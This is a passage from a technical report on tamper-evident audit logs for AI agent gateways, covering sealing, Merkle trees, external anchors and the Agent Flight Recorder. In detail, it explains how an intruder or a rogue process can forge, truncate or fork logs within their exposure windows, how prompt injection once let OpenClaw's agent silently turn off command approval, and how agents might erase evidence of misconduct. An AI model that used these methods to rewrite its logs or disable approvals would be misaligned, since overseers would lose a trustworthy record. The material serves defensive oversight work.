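Anyone who has K(8) can compute K(9) and all later keys by hashing, but not K(7), because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The checker starts from the copy of K(1), recomputes every key in turn and tests every seal. This gives the log forward integrity, meaning that someone who takes over the machine cannot forge entries sealed before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey's method also makes those earlier entries unreadable to the intruder, which is useful for agent logs because they often contain other people's data.

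In the example, the gateway has sealed seven entries by 10:01:00 and holds K(8). The background process can read K(8), but to forge entries 5 to 7 it would need K(5), K(6) and K(7), which no longer exist. It can still overwrite the text of those entries, but the check then fails at entry 5. The investigator learns that entries 1 to 4 are genuine and that somebody altered the next three, but can't recover their original contents from the seals.

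The attacker can forge many more entries by reading the key at 10:00:31. The gateway writes entry 5 after the second command has finished, so the key on disk while the command runs is still K(5). From it, the attacker can compute K(6) and K(7) and put correct seals on false versions of entries 5, 6 and 7. Only entries 1 to 4 remain protected. A gateway could narrow this gap by sealing a separate record before it runs each command, as Sharif's draft requires in some cases. The text of the command and the rule that allowed it would then be sealed with a key that no longer existed when the command started.

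In either case, an investigator can't trust what the gateway wrote after the takeover. Whoever holds K(8) can compute all the keys that follow. An intruder who controls the gateway doesn't need the key, because the gateway will seal any false entry it receives. An investigator therefore can't prove from the log that entry 8 is accurate, although it is.

The scheme depends on erasing old keys, which is difficult. Replacing a key file can leave the old contents on the disk until the system reuses the space. A backup or virtual machine snapshot may also include the key file, and anyone who can read that copy can forge every entry made since. Waxseal is written in Python, which cannot wipe a key from memory, according to the waxseal documentation. The off-host copy of K(1) is even more sensitive because its holder, who may be the operator, can forge the whole log.

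### Truncating a sealed log

Separate seals also fail to reveal deletions from the end of the log. If the background process deletes entries 5 to 7 together with their seals, the seals on entries 1 to 4 remain valid, and a checker that looks only at seals finds nothing wrong. The attacker must then stop the log at that point, perhaps by faking a machine crash. Otherwise the gateway would seal its next entry with K(8), where the checker expects K(5).

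The current key can reveal that entries were deleted from the end of the log. If the log ends at entry 4, the machine should hold K(5). If it holds K(8) instead, three entries are missing, and the attacker cannot restore K(5) to hide this. waxseal detects truncation this way. The attacker could delete the key file, but a missing key should make any investigator suspicious.

Di Ma and Gene Tsudik, in papers of 2008 and 2009, proposed a more thorough answer, which is to merge the seals. After each entry, the gateway signs the entry with the current key, combines the new signature with the running total and overwrites the old total. Only the total remains on the machine:

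S(i) = combine(S(i−1), s(i))

Here s(i) is the signature on entry i. At 10:01:00, the machine in the example holds S(7), which covers all seven entries. To pass off the first four as the complete log, the attacker would need S(4), which the gateway overwrote when it sealed entry 5. Computing S(4) from S(7) would require s(5), s(6) and s(7), and the gateway has kept neither these signatures nor the keys that made them. An attacker who copied S(4) and K(5) at 10:00:31 could still roll the log back to that moment, but no further.

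With signatures instead of authentication codes, anyone can check the total using a public key, so there is no off-host copy of a secret to leak. But a wrong total shows only that the log has changed, not where, and checking one entry means processing all of them. Signatures also take more computation than authentication codes, although this hardly matters for a gateway that logs a few tool calls a minute.

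### Sealing in the systemd journal

Many Linux distributions include journald, a logging service that offers forward-secure sealing. It is part of systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, and it automatically collects the output of any gateway that runs as a systemd service. Even without sealing, an agent running under an ordinary account can add entries to the journal but cannot rewrite existing ones, because journald runs with its own privileges. Sealing is for cases where an intruder has gained administrator rights.

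According to the systemd manual page *journalctl(1)*, a setup command creates two keys. The sealing key stays on the machine, and the administrator should store the verification key elsewhere. By default, journald replaces the sealing key every 15 minutes, not after every entry. The manual warns that a longer interval leaves more time in which nobody can detect alterations. The example session lasts 70 seconds, so an intruder with administrator access at 10:01:00 would find the key for all seven entries still on the disk, unless an interval ended during the session. The operator can set a shorter interval, but this uses more processor time.

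Some systems do use journal sealing. According to its *Forward Secure Sealing* documentation, Ghaf, a platform built from separate virtual machines, turns sealing on when logging is enabled and keeps the 15-minute interval. It gives each virtual machine its own keys and checks the seals at every start.

Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, examined journald's code in systemd version 252 and found three flaws, which received public vulnerability numbers in 2023. The flaws were in how journald and its checking program used the cryptography, which was itself sound.

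The worst of them allowed an intruder to forge old entries. Each key belongs to an interval of clock time, and the checker rejected entries that were too new for their key, but not entries that were too old. An intruder could therefore alter last week's entries and seal them again with today's key, which is on the machine. Dörre and Ottenhues wrote a program that did this. The altered journal passed verification for the same period as the original but displayed different contents. Their suggested patch adds the missing comparison and changes only the checker, so existing journals would still work.

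Another flaw allowed truncation. When an interval passes without any entries, journald changes the key but writes no seal. An attacker can therefore delete several sealed intervals and resume logging, and the checker accepts the gap as a period without entries. The last flaw was that the checker only partly verified the indexes that speed up journal searches. An attacker could alter them to hide entries from an investigator who filtered the log by a pattern of service names, though a full listing would still show the entries. The researchers also noticed that the default display uses the time supplied by the program that sent the entry, if there is one, and the checker never compares this time with the sealing interval.

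Dörre and Ottenhues reported all this to systemd's developers in January 2023. In March the developers replied that none of it was a security vulnerability. That is hard to accept for the re-sealing flaw, because a seal doesn't protect entries if an intruder can alter them and then renew it. Debian's *CVE-2023-31438* lists the systemd packages in Debian 11 and 12 as vulnerable to the truncation flaw, but OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, was still marked "disputed" when OSV updated it in October 2026. Newer versions of systemd may have fixed this flaw. sdjournal, an independent library for reading journal files, rejects missing intervals in any file with a "sealed continuous" flag, which suggests that systemd has changed its format to expose them.

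Operators should first check whether sealing works on their machine. Users in a Fedora forum thread, *Systemd journal forward secure sealing*, found that Fedora builds systemd without it to avoid depending on libgcrypt, a cryptographic library. In a bug report about Debian's *journald*, a user who had set up sealing on several machines described errors when journald switched to a new log file, sometimes almost daily. Administrators who see such errors when there is no attacker learn to ignore the alarm.

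### Sealing inside the kernel

An intruder with administrator rights can also exploit a much shorter delay. When Linux records system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, it places each record in a queue in memory, and a separate program later writes the queue to disk. Records of the attack that gained the intruder administrator rights may still be in the queue when the attack succeeds. Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 that an attacker can alter them there, before sealing the log on disk can protect them.

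Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a logger called Nitro that seals each record in the kernel before the record enters any queue. Nitro uses eBPF, the mechanism behind Agent-Warden, so an administrator can install it without rebuilding the kernel. For each record M, it updates a running total T:

T ← T ⊕ MAC(K, M)

MAC is a fast authentication code called Chaskey, and ⊕ is XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. Nitro then immediately replaces the key K and a second secret, the state S, with values computed from the old state. The researchers assume that an attacker needs slightly longer to gain administrator rights than Nitro needs for these steps. If so, the keys that authenticated the log entries recording the attack are gone before the attacker can read the kernel's memory.

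Earlier kernel loggers either left the log open to truncation or could not show where it had changed. KennyLoggings, the 2020 system by Paccagnella and colleagues, stores a readable seal for every record, so an attacker can cut the log short and present an older seal as the current one. QuickLog2, from 2022, keeps only a total and cannot show where the log changed. Nitro keeps a total, T, and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it, T ⊕ X, where X is a mask that it also computes from the secret state and then discards. An intruder can't decrypt an old copy, and so can't present the old total as the current one. An auditor with the initial secrets can recompute all the copies and find the last one that matches, and every record up to that point is genuine. Zhao and colleagues prove that defeating Nitro requires either breaking Chaskey or guessing the total, which is 64 bits long in their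 implementation.

To run faster, Nitro gives each processor core its own key, state and total, so no core has to wait for another. It also encodes records compactly, which leaves far less data to seal. In a test that simulated a mail server, its records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit program.

Zhao and colleagues measured extra processor time and lost data, not records per second. They ran seven stress tests 30 times each on a 36-core virtual machine. The tests included the mail server and compiling the Linux kernel. With 16 threads running at once, the losses were as follows.

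| Logger | Seals its records | Log data lost, by test |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's sealing added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 increased processor time by between 16% and 895%. The paper reports that Nitro outperformed earlier systems by 10 to 25 times on the stress tests and 2 to 10 times on everyday software such as the Firefox browser and the Nginx web server. The comparison with QuickLog2 somewhat overstates the benefit of Nitro's cryptography, because QuickLog2 is built on the standard Linux audit program, which discards records under load even without sealing. The comparison with eAudit, a fast logger without seals, is more informative. Adding Nitro's sealing to eAudit raised its processor overhead almost sixfold and its losses about 35-fold, so most of Nitro's advantage comes from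 designing the sealing and the buffering together.

The researchers also replayed two known attacks 20 times each, and Nitro detected the tampering every time and recovered the unaltered records. In these trials, it saved an encrypted total after every record. It normally saves them less often, so an auditor would locate the change less precisely.

Nitro seals each record before buffering it. If the buffer then overflows and drops the record, the record still counts towards the total, so a log that nobody had tampered with would fail the check. The paper does not discuss this possibility, which arises even with a loss of 2%.

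An agent gateway that logs a few tool calls a minute doesn't need this speed for its own log. Nitro is more relevant to the operating system's record of what the agent's commands did. It covers network connections, which Agent-Warden does not, so it should record the upload at 10:00:52. However, the paper's list of monitored calls omits file renames and the `io_uring` interface. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot stop an intruder from erasing the log from the disk.

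### Why an honest log can fail its check

A log that nobody has touched may fail verification because records were lost or, more commonly, because a hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, not its meaning. Many gateways write entries in JSON, a text format that allows fields in any order, with or without spaces between them. Suppose the gateway hashes `{"tool":"shell","status":0}` and stores the two values in a database. A checker that later rebuilds the entry as `{"status": 0, "tool": "shell"}` has the same information but gets a different hash.

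Programs avoid this by serialising entries (turning them into bytes) in one fixed way. This canonical form sets the order of the fields, the spacing, and how numbers and special characters are written. The JavaScript package json-seal puts each record into such a form before signing it, so that a later hash always covers the same bytes. A simpler method is to store the exact bytes that the gateway hashed and never rebuild them. waxseal does this with the content of an entry, which it treats as bytes with no structure.

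The opposite fault, in which two different entries produce the same bytes, is more dangerous. It can happen when a program joins fields without marking where each one ends. Approval-list item 14 with exit status 0 and item 1 with exit status 40 both become `140`, and an attacker could exchange one for the other without changing the hash. Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity. Nitro doesn't need to mark where the fixed part of a record ends, because the name of the system call already determines its length.

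A fixed form works only until the developers change it, and agent software changes often. waxseal's documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed set without giving the new format a version number. The checker applied the new rule to the old entries, and all of them failed, as if someone had rewritten the whole history. In a related case from August 2026, the developers of beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally released a database change. When they went back to the earlier program, it would not open the newer database unless the safety check was switched off entirely.

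Each entry should therefore identify its own format. witseal, a package for checking signed records, reads a version number and picks the matching test. waxseal computes the identifier by hashing a description of the format, so developers can't change the format and forget to change the identifier. It reports an entry with an unrecognized identifier as "unverifiable" instead of "tampered".

That distinction prevents false alarms, but an attacker might use it to hide tampering. According to its documentation, waxseal first checks the links between entries, then looks up each entry's format, and recomputes the entry's hash only if it knows the format. An attacker could apparently rewrite entry 5, leave its stored hash alone so that entry 6 still linked to it, and give it an invented format identifier. The checker would then report the entry as unverifiable rather than forged. Operators know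 when they last upgraded their software, so they should treat an unknown format at any other time as a sign of tampering.

Programs also tend to convert old entries to a new format during upgrades, which breaks the chain even if the developers label the versions carefully. A safer procedure is to close the old log, leave its entries unchanged and keep a copy of the program that can check them. The new log can then begin with an entry that contains the last hash of the old one.

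## Merkle trees, outside anchors and write-once storage

A copy of a chain's last hash on another machine can expose any change to the log, but it is a clumsy way to prove that a single entry is in the log. Suppose a customer holds the last hash of the example log and wants this proof for entry 5. The operator has to hand over entries 5 to 8, because the customer must recompute every link after entry 5 to reach the last hash. In a log of a million entries, the operator might have to hand over nearly all of them, including any private data they contain. With a Merkle tree, the operator can provide a small number of hashes instead of the other entries.

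### A tree over the eight events

The gateway hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, the root of the tree. In the diagram, n(5) is the hash of entry 5, and n(5–6) is the hash of n(5) and n(6) together.

```
                     root = n(1–8)
                /                     \
           n(1–4)                     n(5–8)
          /      \                   /      \
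     n(1–2)      n(3–4)         n(5–6)      n(7–8)
     /   \       /   \          /   \       /   \
   n(1)  n(2)  n(3)  n(4)     n(5)  n(6)  n(7)  n(8)
```

To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the operator gives the customer the entry and three hashes: n(6), n(7–8) and n(1–4). The customer, who already has the root, checks this inclusion proof in four steps:

1. Hash entry 5 to get n(5).
2. Hash n(5) with n(6) to get n(5–6).
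3. Hash n(5–6) with n(7–8) to get n(5–8).
4. Hash n(1–4) with n(5–8) and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 5 is in the log, unaltered and in fifth place. The customer sees only hashes of the other seven entries, but could still guess entry 6 if it is short or predictable.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the customer kept the root n(1–4) from when the log had four entries, and the operator now presents a root for eight. The operator has to supply one more hash, n(5–8). The customer hashes the old root with it, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

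One hash is enough here because the first four entries fill exactly half the tree. Other sizes can need more, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a procedure that works for any two sizes. When a log grows from three entries to eight, the procedure produces the four hashes n(3), n(4), n(1–2) and n(5–8). The customer rebuilds the old root from n(1–2) and n(3), and the new root from all four.

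For a log of N entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. With a million entries and SHA-256, an inclusion proof has at most 20 hashes (640 bytes) and a consistency proof at most 21 (672 bytes). Each time the log doubles, both limits rise by one hash.

Laurie and colleagues also put a 0x00 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an attacker could present the pair n(5), n(6) as the text of a single entry. Its hash would be n(5–6), which is in the tree, so the false entry would pass.

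A Merkle tree on the gateway's own disk is no safer than a hash chain there, because a process that can rewrite the log can also rebuild the tree. A reader can rely on the proofs only if they got the root hash from somewhere that process could not write to.

### Anchors and the exposure window

An anchor is a hash that summarises the log so far and is stored where the log's owner cannot change it. Suppose the example gateway sends its root to be anchored after every fourth entry. It sends the first root at 10:00:15, after entry 4. At 10:01:00, the background process overwrites entries 5 to 7. The gateway sends the second root at 10:01:10, after entry 8. To compute that root, it reads the log from the disk, so it hashes the false entries along with the rest.

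An investigator who later checks the log against both anchors finds that it matches, so the second anchor serves as evidence for the wrong version. The consistency proof between the anchors is also valid, because the first four entries are unchanged.

A safer design would have the gateway hash each entry as it writes it and keep n(5), n(6) and n(7) in memory. The second root would then cover the original entries, and the false ones would fail the check. This works as long as the attacker cannot reach the gateway's memory and the gateway does not restart and rebuild the tree from the file.

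Alternatively, the gateway could send a copy of each entry to another machine as it writes the log. By 10:01:00, that machine would have the originals of entries 5 to 7, and comparing its copies with the local log would show which entries had changed and what they contained before. An anchor after every entry would also expose the rewrite, but nobody could recover the originals from hashes.

The exposure window is the time between when an entry is written and when an anchor or an off-host copy protects it. With anchors after entries 4 and 8, entries 5, 6 and 7 had windows of 39, 30 and 18 seconds. The process overwrote them after 29, 20 and 8 seconds, all within their windows. If a gateway writes an entry every g seconds and anchors every k entries, the longest window is about k × g seconds.

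### Getting entries off the machine in time

Even a logger that sends or stores every entry has some delay. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, measured it for three Linux programs that record system calls. Once a second, a script noted the time and the length of the log file. The researchers then found the last entry before that point in the file and subtracted its timestamp from the time the script had noted.

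On a busy machine, the standard audit program and another logger, sysdig, lagged by 1 to 10 seconds. eAudit, the fast logger that Zhao and colleagues compared with Nitro, lagged by about a tenth of a second. But on a nearly idle machine, eAudit's average lag rose to almost 10 seconds, and some delays approached 100 seconds. Each processor core had its own buffer that only that core could empty, so an idle core's last few records could stay in its buffer. A personal gateway's machine is idle much of the time, and a 10-second lag in the gateway's log would have been enough to lose entry 7.

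Mishra and Sekar compared these delays with the speed of real attacks. The three fastest of 15 known ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator rights on Linux took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger. An attacker using any of these three could therefore stop the logger before the record of the attack reached the disk.

Their own system, WinSeal, lets busy cores empty the buffers of idle ones. It sends the records over an encrypted connection to a server where the sender can add records but not change old ones. Its delay was between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10, so the 8-millisecond attack might occasionally succeed. In tests with very heavy logging, it slowed programs by 9.5% in total, only about 1.1% more than eAudit.

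A network fault makes the delay longer, because records pile up on the machine until the connection returns. During an outage, WinSeal can also seal each record with an authentication code, which adds another 5.5% overhead. The key for each code depends on the record's sequence number, so an auditor can still verify the next record after one is dropped, which Nitro's running total does not allow.

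Mishra and Sekar think seals alone are a poor substitute for a copy, because an attacker can still delete the sealed records. An analyst who knows only that records are missing has to assume that the attacker reached everything on the machine. Lost evidence also weakens deterrence. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show that more frequent audits cannot deter every agent if erasing the evidence costs an agent less than it gains by misconduct. In their model, even rare audits can deter every agent if the evidence survives, the penalty is large enough and the agent cannot find out in advance when an audit will come.

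An attacker may also stop the copying. In the example, the second command could have shut down the program that forwards entries before the gateway wrote entry 5. The remote log would then end at entry 4, with no false entries but no record of the theft. To detect this, the gateway can send a short signal every few seconds, even when the agent is idle, and the log server can raise an alarm when the signals stop.

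### Different histories for different readers

Off-host copies and anchors protect the log from a process on the gateway's machine. An operator who wants to deceive people can keep two logs. Event 5 rewrites the policy file in the first log but is a harmless clean-up in the second. The operator shows the first log to an insurer and the second to the customer whose credentials leaked. Both readers receive a root, and every inclusion and consistency proof they ask for is valid because each log is internally consistent. Security researchers call this a split view, a fork or equivocation.

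The best-known system with this problem is Certificate Transparency, which publishes the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, each built as a Merkle tree, so that website owners can find any issued by mistake or to an impostor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different clients inconsistent views, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. They leave remedies to other work.

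One remedy is for readers to compare the roots they have received, which researchers call gossiping. *VCT* (2026) applies this to conversations with language models. Two of a user's devices exchange signed roots over an encrypted channel and check whether their histories agree or have forked. Because the roots are signed, the user can give two conflicting ones to a third party as proof. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using existing relationships, such as contact lists in a messaging app, instead of a trusted public notice board or a separate gossip network. An insurer and a customer who never communicate would still not find the fork.

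Witnesses remove the need for readers to find one another. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root with fewer than q signatures from the log's w witnesses. An operator therefore needs 2q signatures to get two conflicting histories accepted, so at least 2q − w witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. Requiring four signatures raises that number to three, but then the log cannot publish a new root if two witnesses are offline. Witnesses see only hashes, so they cannot tell whether an entry is true.

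Agreement on the root does not prevent omissions either. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, modelled Certificate Transparency in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They found that the system is guaranteed to identify the party responsible for a fraudulent certificate only if the log is honest. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it to the tree, typically within 24 hours. A dishonest log could return the promise and never add the certificate. Every reader would see the same incomplete tree, so comparing roots would not reveal the omission.

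To catch the omission, someone who holds the promise has to ask for an inclusion proof. Google does this with promises collected from Chrome users who have opted in. Treitz and Künnemann found that such auditing removes the need to trust the log, but gossiping does not. They also found that none of the browsers they considered checks inclusion proofs itself, partly because asking for a proof reveals to the log which site the user is visiting.

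For agent logs, the equivalent of the promise is a signed receipt that the operator gives a customer for each action concerning them. The customer can later demand proof that the action is in the log. But a 24-hour delay would be far too long for an agent, since the example session lasts only 70 seconds.

### Places for an anchor or a copy

Where the evidence should go depends on whom the operator needs to convince. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a company's purchase orders against its invoices and delivery receipts. The company's internal auditors have a second agent repeat the checks using the provider's logs. The paper's proposed grading scheme gives this audit a zero, no better than if the first agent had vouched for itself, because someone with access to the host could have rewritten the logs and the two agents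 share a model family and data connections.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several kinds of anchor by trust, cost and survival. The table uses the paper's cost ratings in the last four rows and adds two places that can hold whole entries.

| Place | Whom the reader must trust | Cost | What survives if the gateway's machine is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
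| Separate log server | The server's administrator | A second machine to run and secure | The entries |
| Write-once cloud storage | The cloud company and the account's owner | Storage fees for the whole retention period | The entries |
| Cloud digest files | The holder of the signing key | Negligible | Signed hashes, and the log files if nobody has deleted them |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Low | A signed hash with a time, if someone kept a copy |
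| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Low | The root, if others have copies |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Medium | The root |

A separate log server is the simplest choice for an owner whose main worry is the agent. The gateway's login on that server must permit adding entries but not changing or deleting them, because any process that steals the login gets the same permissions. If one person administers both the gateway and the log server, the server's copy of the log is no evidence against that person.

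Write-once storage enforces the same rule through the cloud company. Amazon's S3 Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a file early. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it until the retention period ends, not even the account's main administrator. An operator can still destroy the evidence by closing the whole account, which removes the files. Someone can also upload a newer version under the same name as a locked file, and an investigator who opens only the latest version might read a forgery even though the original is still stored. Since the gateway uploads whole files, it must either create one for every entry or collect entries into batches, which lengthens the exposure window.

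Cloud digest files separate the party that signs the log from the party that might want to change it. CloudTrail, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service, records activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Every hour, it delivers a signed digest file that lists the hashes of that hour's log files. Because CloudTrail hashes the files it delivers, a change that an intruder makes in storage before the next digest should still be detectable. The gateway in the example missed the change because it hashed the altered file on its own disk.

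An intruder who takes over the customer's account can't forge AWS's signature but may be able to delete both the logs and the digests, because they are stored in the same bucket. AWS suggests protecting the digests with MFA Delete, which requires a code from a second device. After turning on validation, the customer still has to run the check.

According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, so a missing digest can't be mistaken for inactivity. If someone switches validation off and on again, no digest ever covers the log files from the interval, and the next chain begins with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty. An investigator should ask who did this. A delivery fault can also make the chain look broken until CloudTrail sends the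 missing digests.

CloudTrail covers an agent's use of AWS, not the commands it runs on the owner's laptop. For its own log, a gateway could send a hash to an independent timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The token proves that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that it was the only log. An operator could get valid tokens for both the version it shows the insurer and the version it shows the customer. The gateway also has to keep the token off-host, because an attacker could delete a local one and request a new token for a forged log. The new token would have a later time, but nobody would have the old one to compare it with.

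A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the anchors they compare, only a public blockchain works for two organisations that haven't first agreed on whom to trust. They concede that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who can agree beforehand on a transparency log or timestamping authority may find it cheaper and simpler.

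Even with a blockchain, readers need to know before any dispute which account belongs to the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect the operator to publish this separately. An operator who hasn't done so could anchor two histories from two accounts and, when a dispute arises, name the more convenient one.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines these methods and measured what each layer contributes. For each action, it saves much the same information as the full record of event 5, along with hashes of the agent's code and skills, but it leaves out the model's reasoning. The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then links the batches by combining each tree's root M(t) with the previous batch's value:

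R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The blockchain stores only the 32-byte R(t) and a reference to the previous value. The operator keeps the events and can encrypt each with a separate key, then give an auditor the keys to, for example, only three events out of a thousand. The recorder derives these keys from a key for the whole batch. The operator therefore cannot erase an event by deleting only its key, because anyone with the batch key could derive that key again.

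The researchers tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. The main workload was synthetic, with up to 10,000 events from eight types of tool. They repeated the timing runs 30 times on one Apple computer. These are the results for 10,000 events.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
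| Schema | Structured fields in a fixed binary form | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | Tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | Blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The full system adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. The paper's abstract states that it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but these are totals. The median time also doesn't reflect the slowest step, because only one event in 100 closes a batch. That event takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the blockchain transaction. Averaged over the batch, this is roughly 0.3 milliseconds per event, several times the median. Neither figure includes the time the network takes to accept the anchor, and neither would matter to an agent whose tool calls take seconds.

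The researchers checked the timings on real data by replaying five runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, with 38 events in all. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. Almost half of the events were shell commands and none were approvals or delegations, so the replay did not test how the recorder handles either of those.

#### Cost against exposure window

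An anchor costs the same however many events it covers, so a shorter exposure window costs more because it needs more anchors. The researchers made 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, which used an average of 91,800 units of gas each. Ethereum uses gas to measure and charge for work. They calculated prices for 100,000 events, assuming one event a second. Anchoring was about 3,000 times cheaper, at the prices they assumed, on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk.

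| Events per anchor | Exposure window | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Many agents log far less than one event a second. The example gateway writes an entry about every 10 seconds, so a batch of 100 would take about 17 minutes to fill, and the session ended before even a batch of 10 would have filled. A slow agent should close its batches at fixed time intervals. At the layer-2 price of about a quarter of a cent per anchor, an agent that logs 300 events a day could anchor each one separately for about 70 cents a day, but the public timestamps would then reveal when it was active.

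These prices fluctuate with fees. Many layer-2 networks also rely on a single operator to order transactions, and if that operator fails, the exposure window grows until service resumes. The gateway's owner can also lengthen the window deliberately by delaying anchors, and nobody else will notice unless someone outside is watching for them.

#### Detection by layer

To measure detection, the researchers attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end.

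| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain's 90% means that it caught changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the change to the last event in the log because no later event contained that event's hash. The same check would have caught 9,999 of 10,000 changes if the researchers had tried every position, so the 90% reflects their choice of positions, not the odds of catching an attacker.

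The tree revealed the change to the last event because the recorder had already stored that event's hash when it closed the batch. The 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event happened to complete a batch. If the log had ended partway through a batch, the last event would not have had this protection unless the recorder had closed that batch early.

These tests appear to have left the old hashes in place. An attacker who can rewrite every local file could edit the event and then recompute the chain, the tree and the value of every later batch. The Chain and Merkle configurations keep all of this on the machine, so their detection rate would fall to zero. The full configuration would still expose changes to any batch that reached the blockchain before the attack, provided that the reader compares the log with the right anchors. It would not protect events in the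 open batch. With batches of 100, all eight events in the example would be in the open batch unless earlier activity had nearly filled it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their detection rates depend on the evidence available to the checker, and that detecting a deletion from the end of the log after a takeover requires off-host copies. If the operator loses the only copy of the events, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it. They also exclude completeness from the recorder's goals.

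The fork result similarly depends on the reader having the correct anchor. The researchers anchored one version of the log, made a second with a separate recorder and compared it with the first version's anchors. Different events give different roots, so a mismatch was certain. The test confirms that a reader with the correct anchor can reject a false history. A timestamp or signed digest from the same moment would also allow this if the reader had it.

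The experiment included no such alternative. The only comparison was with an unprotected plain JSON log, and the researchers leave a comparison with signed digests or timestamped logs for future work. Their finding that only the blockchain configuration let a neutral third party verify the log is therefore true of the five configurations they tested, four of which had no outside anchor.

#### Searching the records

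The last experiment tested how easily an investigator could find the relevant events. The researchers planted failures in three synthetic scenarios: a prompt injection, an agent that acted on the wrong environment, and a dispute between two organisations. They searched the plain log by keyword and the structured logs by field, then measured precision, the share of results that were relevant.

In the prompt-injection scenario, a text search for the policy check that mattered returned 79 events, one of which was correct (precision 0.013). A text search for the delegated action returned all 13 delegations in the log, again with one correct (precision 0.077). Searching by field returned only the correct event in both cases. In the wrong-environment scenario, a text search for "staging" returned two events instead of one.

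The researchers wrote the queries and knew which events they had planted, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from the search tool. The Schema configuration did just as well on these searches without hashes or anchors, so those did not cause the improvement. A tool that searches by field should also find the right events in an ordinary JSON log with the same fields.

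## How control files get altered and how gateways guard them

An anchored log can show that somebody changed an agent's rules, but the agent may already have acted under the new ones. In the example, approvals were off for only 34 seconds, which was long enough for the theft. Operators therefore also need control files that are hard to change. Two cases from spring 2026 involved different ways of changing control files. OpenClaw's agents could change their own settings through a tool the gateway provided, and a piece of malware wrote directly to coding agents' settings files.

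### OpenClaw's configuration tool

OpenClaw gives its agent a tool named `gateway` for managing the gateway. In early 2026 this tool could also write to the configuration, so an owner could change a setting by asking in chat instead of editing a file. Only sessions acting for the owner could use the tool. That restriction is weak against prompt injection because the injected text reaches the model inside the owner's session.

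Until late March, the tool accepted changes to the setting that makes the agent ask before it runs a command. OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026), the advisory on this flaw, reports that an agent could silently switch approval off and then run commands without anyone's consent. The developers had grounds to dismiss the report, since they regard anyone who can modify the state directory as a trusted operator, but they accepted it, wrote a fix on 27 March and shipped it in version 2026.3.28. Their security model trusts the operator but not the model, and it relies on the tool's guard to separate the two.

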